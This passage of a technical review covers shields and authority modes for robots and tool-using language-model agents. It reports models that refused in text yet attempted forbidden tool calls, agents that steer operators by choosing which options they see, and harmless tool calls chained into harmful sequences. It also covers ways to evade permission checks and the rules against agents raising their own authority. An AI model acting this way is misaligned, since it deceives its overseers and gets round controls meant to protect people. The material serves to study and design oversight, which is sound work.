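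The method seems to miss part of the winning region only rarely. Anand and colleagues tested it on more than 1,400 games, which they adapted from a synthesis competition and extended with random objectives, and it never missed any of the region. When objectives arrived one at a time, it took 91 milliseconds on average, compared with 208 for the best existing complete solver, which had to start again each time. When all objectives were available from the start, the existing solver was faster, averaging 47 milliseconds against 60, so the method's advantage comes from reusing earlier work.

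The same templates handle failed actions. Suppose a robot must keep delivering parcels to either of two docks, and the road to one becomes impassable. The template already lists both roads as acceptable, so the robot can take the other without new computation. In general, the program marks the failed action as unsafe and checks for conflicts, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. If it finds a conflict, it solves the game again without the failed action.

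When a fault comes and goes, the shield excludes the affected action only while it is unavailable. If a conflict would otherwise arise, the guarantee holds only if the action keeps becoming available again for as long as the system keeps returning to that state. Most of the more than 200 games tested had no conflict even when 30% of the agent's possible moves, chosen at random, could fail, and the conflicts that did occur affected few states. Real faults may cause more conflicts than random ones, because a single broken motor can disable the same action in every state.

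Anand and colleagues guarantee correctness after an update only if the system is in the combined winning region when the update takes place, which is again the handover condition. They argue that this condition is easy to meet if the new objectives concern only liveness, because most robots can retrace their path and so reach any goal from any safe position. This argument does not extend to a new safety requirement, because a robot that can retrace its path may already be in the newly forbidden area.

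The main tests by Anand and colleagues measured the effect of enforcement strength, so they give little evidence about updates. A test in the 2026 version comes closer. They trained a simulated lunar lander to touch down safely anywhere, then placed a landing pad at a random position and used the shield to guide the lander there. The lander's motion was too complex for a provably correct shield, so they modeled it as a crude grid in which each command moves the lander by one cell. With a suitable enforcement strength, the lander touched down quickly and safely on the pad in 87% of 200 runs. The result is encouraging for such a simple model, but the proof does not cover it.

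### Repairing a violated assumption

Both methods so far assume that the model of the environment remains correct. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where an assumption about the environment turns out to be false. It uses GR(1), a restricted temporal logic in which every specification has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". Both the assumptions and the guarantees can include goals that must be met again and again. Computing a controller takes polynomial time, far less than full temporal logic can require.

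Their first example is a pump in a mine. It must run after the water has been high, and it must stay off after methane has been present, because it could cause an explosion:

$$\mathrm{G}(\text{high water}\rightarrow \mathrm{X}\,\text{pump}),\qquad \mathrm{G}(\text{methane}\rightarrow \mathrm{X}\,\neg\text{pump}).$$

The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees contradict each other and the shield's behavior is undefined.

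A monitor compares every step with the assumptions. If it detects a violation, the agent pauses and a repair program takes over. The program uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. It first weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened. A synthesis tool then checks whether the original guarantees are still achievable. If they are not, the tool produces a strategy by which the environment could force a violation, and the repair program weakens the guarantees until this strategy no longer violates them. This may take several rounds before the tool can compute a new shield.

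For the pump, the program drops the false assumption and changes the first guarantee to

$$\mathrm{G}\big((\text{high water}\wedge\neg\text{methane})\rightarrow \mathrm{X}\,\text{pump}\big).$$

Weakening either the water rule or the methane rule would remove the contradiction. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the water rule because they consider pumping while methane is present to be the greater danger. In a real mine, someone would have to record that priority before the repair program uses it.

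The researchers also wanted high water to always be cleared eventually. The synthesis tool showed that this was impossible if methane could persist forever, so they added the assumption that there will always be another two consecutive steps without methane. A monitor can never confirm that this assumption has been violated, because the methane might still clear later, so it can only warn after a long wait.

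In the tests, the agent also had to save electricity, whose price varied. High water and methane never occurred together during training but could afterwards. The table shows average results after training. Compliance means satisfying both the methane rule and the repaired water rule.

| Controller | Reward | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller for the original specification | −821 | 0% |
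| Fixed controller for the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Agent with a fixed shield that steps aside when the rules conflict | −747 | 0% |
| Agent with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

The agent earned only slightly less reward with the adaptive shield than with the fixed one. Two constrained-learning algorithms met the safety requirement during training but almost never after the change. An engineer who had foreseen the conflict could have written the repaired rule by hand, so the method is mainly useful for conflicts that nobody foresaw.

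The second test used *Seaquest*. The original specification assumed that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step underwater. In the test environment, consumption doubled once 48 units were left. The repair program dropped the false assumption, found that the guarantees could no longer be met, and removed two goals that required the submarine to keep rescuing divers. It kept the rule that oxygen must never run out. The program did not have to discover a new kind of behavior, because the specification already contained a variable for faster consumption and an assumption that it would not occur at this point.

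In the tests, the submarine never ran out of oxygen with the adaptive shield, but almost always did with a fixed shield for the original specification. The average reward was 59 with the adaptive shield and 76 with one that engineers had repaired in advance, but with only five training runs each, this difference could be due to chance. Two constrained-learning algorithms were equally safe but earned only 20 and 22.

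Oxygen consumption doubled when the submarine had 48 units left, which was just enough to reach the surface from anywhere. From the greatest depth, the ascent takes 23 steps, or 46 units at the faster rate. If consumption had doubled at 40 units, a submarine at the bottom could not have survived. The original shield would have allowed it to be there, because the ascent normally takes only 23 units.

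Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification permits the observed events and is achievable, and that the agent still has an allowed action after the repair. But the repaired guarantees may be weaker than the original ones, and the theorem does not rule out weakening a safety rule. For the doomed submarine, no achievable specification could include the oxygen rule. The pause is also a problem outside a simulator, because the water in a mine keeps rising while the repair program runs. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated learning and checking can become slow when specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

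### What each method needs and guarantees

The parametric safety proofs described earlier adapt to new measurements but leave the requirement unchanged. The three methods in this section can change the requirement, each under different conditions.

| Method | What engineers must know in advance | What may change | What holds during the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersecting atomic shields | A model of the motion and all the atomic requirements | Which of the requirements apply | Safety, if new obstacles appear only outside the area already observed |
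| Merging strategy templates | The graph of possible transitions | Safety requirements, goals and available actions | The full specification, if the system is in the new winning region |
| Repairing the specification | The variables, assumptions and original guarantees | Assumptions that prove false, and guarantees that depend on them | An achievable specification, possibly weaker than the original |

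These methods differ when officials close a zone while the drone is inside it. Intersecting the atomic shields would quickly give the correct shield for the new requirement, but the drone would already be outside that shield's winning region. For the same reason, the guarantee for merged templates would not apply either. If the designers had written down the assumption that officials never close an occupied zone, a repair program could replace "never be in a closed zone" with an achievable requirement, such as "leave a closed zone within a minute". The officials may want this, but it is different from the original requirement.

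## Modes that set how much the agent may do

An authority mode changes what the agent may do without approval, even if the physics and the safety specification stay the same. A city might let a delivery drone choose its own route over a river, allow it only to suggest routes near a school, and have an operator take control during a police operation. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) orders such arrangements by how much the agent decides. At the lowest stage, the agent only analyzes and recommends. At higher stages, it plans and works with people, then carries out limited tasks alone under review, and finally works more independently within rules that people can audit.

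Engineers have begun to build such modes into robots and into software that lets language models use tools like file editors and databases. Some of this work includes theorems, but much of it consists of sensible rules without proofs.

### Actions that depend on the mode

Let *A<sub>m</sub>* again be the set of actions available in mode *m*, and *W*\* the winning region of the joint game for all modes. In physical state *s*, the shield then allows

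$$\text{allowed}(s,m)=\{\,a\in A_m:\ T((s,m),a)\subseteq W^*\,\}.$$

An action is therefore allowed only if the current mode includes it and it does not lead to a state from which a violation is unavoidable. In "observe", the drone's agent can only wait. In "suggest" it can also propose a route, in "plan" it can prepare a complete flight for approval, and in "act" it can fly. The agent can again only wait while an operator overrides it. The operator's commands then count as moves of the environment in the game, so the shield must be computed for the worst possible commands unless it checks them too.

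Taking authority away from the agent does not always make a system safer. If one mode offers only some of another mode's actions and nobody else can act instead, its winning region cannot be larger than the other mode's, because every strategy available in the first mode is also available in the second. If an operator switches the drone from "act" to "suggest" while it is flying toward a wall at 6 meters per second, and no pilot is ready to take over, the drone can no longer brake. A switch to less authority must therefore satisfy the handover condition like any other mode change. A simple remedy is to keep braking, hovering and landing available in every mode.

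"Wait" and "ask a person" belong in *A<sub>m</sub>* as actions because both have consequences. A hovering drone drains its battery while it waits, and a car at 20 m/s travels 200 meters while it waits ten seconds for an answer.

Software can usually pause more easily. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for multi-agent systems, includes an "escalated" state in which work stops until a person or an independent authority decides. Work can then return to authorization, planning or execution, or end in termination or failure. It cannot go straight to "completed", so approved work must still pass the usual check of its results.

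To include requests for permission in the game, designers add the pending request and its age to the state. The environment chooses when the answer arrives and whether it is yes or no. If an answer is guaranteed within *D* seconds, the environment may delay it by up to *D*; otherwise, the answer may never come. The shield allows "ask" only if the agent can stay safe for the whole delay and still has a safe action after a refusal.

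An approval can also go out of date. Suppose the drone requests permission to cross the path of another drone that is 60 meters away and approaching at 5 meters per second. The other drone will arrive in 12 seconds and the crossing takes four, so the crossing is safe only if it starts within eight seconds. If the operator approves it after ten seconds, the shield must still block it. Approval can add an action to those the mode permits, but the shield has to check that action again in the current state.

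### Five gears and four governance states

Ramaswamy and Wang (2026), in *Managed Autonomy at Runtime*, build authority modes into a control system with five "gears", abbreviated obs, sug, plan, exec and int. The first four evidently stand for observing, suggesting, planning and executing, and the last probably for some form of intervention. The system advances in discrete time steps, tests the utility of an action before dispatching it, and switches to a fallback when certain events occur.

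Ramaswamy and Wang prove five properties of the design for a single agent. Four of them relate to the three kinds of failure the design addresses. "Execution safety" concerns harm from unverified actions, "monotonic stability" and "eventual stabilization" concern instability from unchecked loops, and "fallback completeness" concerns tasks that break off because nobody planned for an error. The fifth is that the system is equivalent to a gear-constrained MDP, in which the gear limits the available actions.

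This last result supports the formalization above because it expresses gears in the standard model of reinforcement learning, the MDP. The earlier conditions for learning to converge across modes therefore apply to gears too. Safety still depends on which actions each gear leaves out, because an MDP can include dangerous actions.

For several robots working together, Ramaswamy and Wang add a second layer with four governance states: stable, meta, assisted and regulated. Each robot has its own gear, which controls its individual actions, while the governance state sets how much autonomy the system has overall. The system chooses this state from evidence it collects during operation. Some decisions require the robots to agree. Ramaswamy and Wang study the group's stability using Lyapunov analysis, which tracks a quantity that must shrink as a system settles.

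Ramaswamy and Wang also prove that, under certain assumptions, the robots never collide. Any such proof needs limits on how far a faulty arm can stray and how long the others take to react, and it holds only while the real faults and delays stay within those limits.

The system was tested on a simulated assembly cell with three UR5 industrial robot arms, using fault sizes based on measurements by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology of how an arm's accuracy degrades. Over 10,000 random episodes, it detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, and did so 3.5 times faster.

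This comparison is hard to interpret because the baseline monitor misses almost 98% of anomalies, and nearly any working detector would look good beside it. A conventional fault detector for robot arms would have been a more demanding baseline. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the gears from the effect of several robots sharing information. The detection rate is hard to judge without the false alarm rate, because a monitor that raised an alarm at every step would detect every anomaly.

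With 10,000 episodes, chance has little influence on the percentages. The realism of the simulation matters more. The measurements make the size of the faults plausible, but the researchers still had to model when faults occur, how they develop and what the sensors register. The simulation can therefore show that the system's logic works for the modeled faults, but not that a factory meets the assumptions of the collision proof.

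### A governance layer for robots

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) places a separate program, the governance layer, between a robot's planner and its motors. The planner, which may be a language model, requests a skill such as grasping an object. Each skill has a description that lists its preconditions, the permissions it needs, its level of risk and whether the robot can undo it. The governance layer allows the request, modifies it, denies it or escalates it to a person. Modifying a request is a form of graded enforcement. For example, the layer may let the robot grasp an object near people, but with less force and speed.

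The rules depend on where the robot is working, such as in a simulator, alone in a workshop or in a space it shares with people. The designers can also choose among five kinds of human authority: a person must approve every action beforehand, must approve only the risky ones, can interrupt the robot, can take direct control, or can only review its actions afterwards.

Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach the motors without passing the checks, because the design has only one path from the planner to the motors. They do not prove that the resulting motion is safe, because that depends on the rules. In the tests, 17 of 507 unauthorized requests passed the checks, in some cases because the planner used a permitted skill in the wrong environment.

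A second theorem is that the layer's detection rate for violations during execution equals the average sensitivity of its monitor. The researchers set this sensitivity to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in four equally common environments, for an average of 0.60, and measured a detection rate of 61.3%. The match confirms that the program works as designed, but it is no evidence of how well a real robot would detect violations, because the rate mostly reflects the sensitivities the researchers chose.

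The comparison with other designs is more useful. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated trials of each design. Unsafe continuation is the share of violations after which the robot continued, and recovery is the share of failures from which it recovered.

| Design | Unauthorized requests blocked | Unsafe continuation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 100% | 46.0% |
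| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-stage filter before execution | 96.2% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The filter blocked requests just as well, but it could not respond to anything that happened after the robot started moving. Classical shields avoid this weakness by checking every step.

The layer was worst at detecting people who came too close, catching only 24.8% of cases. It checked for them only in environments designated as shared with people. This prevents needless stops elsewhere, but when someone walks into a workshop that is supposed to be empty, the layer is, in this report's terms, in the wrong mode and does not protect them.

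Qin and colleagues also tested human approval, and the layer blocked every risky request that lacked it. Because they generated the approvals at random, the test shows that the layer enforces approval but not how well or quickly people would decide.

### Allow, prompt or deny

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, apply a similar idea to language models that read files, run commands or send messages. When the model proposes a tool call, the Agentao software allows it, denies it or prompts a person to confirm it. The answer depends partly on the mode. "Read-only" permits inspection, "workspace-write" permits changes within a project, "full-access" permits most operations, and "plan" permits thinking and safe inspection without side effects. The software checks each call in a fixed order:

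1. It denies calls that a built-in safety check rules out.
2. In read-only mode, it denies every tool not marked as read-only.
3. It denies calls that match a restriction set for the current run.
4. It applies the first matching rule from the host, the application that runs the agent.
5. It applies the first matching rule of the current mode.
6. If no rule matches, it prompts a person if the tool requires confirmation and otherwise allows the call.

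The software checks the host's rules before the mode's, and only read-only mode has its own early check. A host rule that allows file edits would therefore also take effect in "plan" mode, unless an earlier check forbids the edit. The last step relies on someone having marked the tool correctly. The software rejects unknown tools, but it allows a known tool that matches no rule and lacks the mark.

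One of the paper's examples is an agent that answers customer-support tickets. It may look up the customer and draft a reply, but the host's rule allows it to send the reply only if a confidence value is at least 0.9. The model itself supplies this value as an argument to the call, so an overconfident model can satisfy the rule. A value from a separate program would give better protection.

Another example is a nightly summary that runs when nobody is available to approve anything. The host must decide beforehand which tools the agent may use, and the run must end with a clear error if the agent cannot finish. Ending the run is a reasonable way to handle an approval request that nobody answers, because an unfinished summary does no harm.

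Agentao is a set of engineering rules for making permissions explicit and recording decisions for later review. Jin, Jiao and Tong state that it has no formal safety guarantee, and they report no quantitative tests.

### Observing without blocking

A monitor can also record violations without preventing them. In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* compared three modes in 17,420 runs with six language models. In "unmonitored" mode, the model used its tools freely. In "observe" mode, software logged forbidden calls but let them through. In "enforce" mode, the software blocked them and removed personal data from the tools' output. The tools were mock-ups for six fields, including medicine, finance and law. Most requests tried to get the model to retrieve data it was not supposed to access.

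Observing did not significantly change how often the models attempted forbidden calls. This was expected, because the models could not detect the monitor. Enforcement had no detectable effect on attempts either, although the experiment could have missed changes smaller than about 10 percentage points. Enforcement did reduce leaks, meaning runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call and its reply contained personal data. The table gives the range across the six models for three versions of the instructions.

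| Instructions to the model | Runs without a forbidden attempt | Reduction in leaks through enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Check authorization before using a tool | 38–95% | 2–13 points |
| Neutral | 21–80% | 6–31 points |
| Always use the relevant tools first | 15–74% | 5–34 points |

The experiment's design helps explain the lack of a deterrent effect. A run counted as safe only if the model attempted no forbidden call, but the model could discover the enforcement only after a call had been denied, when the run already counted as unsafe. The models also did not learn from one run to the next. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier experiments in which penalties taught reinforcement learning agents to need fewer corrections.

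Instructions to check authorization first raised GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden attempt from 31% to 73%. Even then, the six models refused the request in their text but attempted the forbidden call anyway in a total of 219 runs. Instructions can reduce dangerous proposals, but only a check outside the model can stop the remaining ones.

The enforcement rules were deterministic. Hundreds of automated tests checked them but did not prove them correct. The rules flagged 3.8% of the runs with legitimate requests. Most of these runs came from one model, which tended to retrieve more than the request required.

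### Whether shields can express this kind of governance

A shield takes the set of possible actions as given. *Towards Selection as Power* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) argues that this misses a major source of risk in regulated fields such as finance. An agent that controls which options people consider can steer the outcome without breaking a rule. Suppose ten drone routes meet every requirement, and the agent shows the operator only the three that earn it the most reward. A shield would pass all three. The objection is particularly relevant to "suggest" mode, where the operator's choice is supposed to be the safeguard.

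Designers can model much of this in the game by treating "show this list" as an action and including the list in the state. The specification can then require that every list contain the shortest safe route and the option of not flying. This is an ordinary safety property, because a single bad list violates it. The objection therefore applies to most existing shields, which check only the final action, but not to the method itself.

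De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz propose a different remedy, in which a separate program generates the options and the agent can only score them and give reasons. Another program then selects among them, partly at random. Treated as a mode, this design removes "choose the options" from the agent's actions.

In tests of the full version of the system, simulated attacks biased the selection in 45% of runs. Averaged over all versions tested, attacks that exaggerated the differences between scores succeeded 83% of the time, while attempts to manipulate the order of the options always failed. Very strict settings prevented every attack, but only by blocking every output. The researchers reply that they wanted to prevent an agent from guaranteeing its preferred outcome, not to remove its influence completely.

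Shields can restrict sequences of actions, which the permission rules described above cannot. Cartagena and Teixeira cite research in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences with a success rate above 90%. Rules that check each call separately cannot detect this, but a shield's automaton can track whether the agent has read customer records and, if it has, block any message to an outside address. However, a shield needs a model of what each action can do, and listing everything a shell command might do is much harder than describing how a drone moves.

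### Who may raise the mode

An agent that could raise its own authority would not be under control. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), the agent can never promote itself to a mode with more authority. It starts by only observing, and a person must authorize its first promotion. Each later promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorization. The system automatically lowers the mode when the quality of the work declines. Each skill has its own mode, so a robot might navigate alone but still need approval to lift something.

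A shield can enforce the rule for later promotions, which is another safety property:

$$\mathrm{G}\big(\text{raise}\rightarrow(\text{evidence}\wedge\text{authorization})\big).$$

Lowering the mode automatically is sensible for software that can stop at any point, but if a robot is holding a heavy load, the system must first find a state where the handover is safe.

A shield can check that an authorization is on record, but not whether the person who gave it understood the evidence. If the agent can choose its own tasks, it might build a good record on easy ones. Whoever can edit the rule or the records can also raise the mode, so the guarantee depends on access controls outside the shield. It is up to the organization or the law to decide who should have this power, and a shield can then enforce that decision.

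### Requirements that nobody can formalize

Some requirements have no adequate formal version. A bank may want its agent to give customers a balanced picture, but a program can check only a substitute for balance. The system by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz requires at least one argument for and one against each option. An agent can meet this rule with a strong argument in favor and a weak one against. In the tests, attempts to skew the arguments still succeeded in 30% of runs.

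Designers can instead send every such case to a person. A shield can enforce that rule if the cases are easy to recognize, for instance by requiring approval for every message to a customer. The shield then guarantees that someone reviews each message, but not that the message is balanced.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes such fixed checkpoints from escalation, in which the agent itself decides when to stop and ask. Escalation is useful when designers can't predict where the agent will need help. But it depends on the agent recognizing its own limits, so it is a poor substitute for a checkpoint where a mistake would be serious. Requests that are too frequent or too vague can also erode people's trust in the system.

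### How long people take to answer

O'Reilly's *fast paths and slow paths*, an opinion piece, warns that requiring human approval for every step makes a system unusably slow or leads teams to bypass the controls. The article offers no data, but arithmetic supports the claim about speed. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and each review takes 30 seconds, reviewing one hour of operation takes more than eight hours. If a shield decides 98% of the cases by itself, reviewing the remaining 20 takes ten minutes.

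A safety guarantee has to account for the operator's peak workload as well as the average. Suppose a storm affects 20 drones at once, each asks the same operator for approval, and the operator needs 30 seconds per request. The last drone then waits ten minutes. The delay *D* in the game has to cover this wait. A shield that assumes an answer within 30 seconds could let a drone ask for approval in a place where it cannot safely hover for ten minutes.
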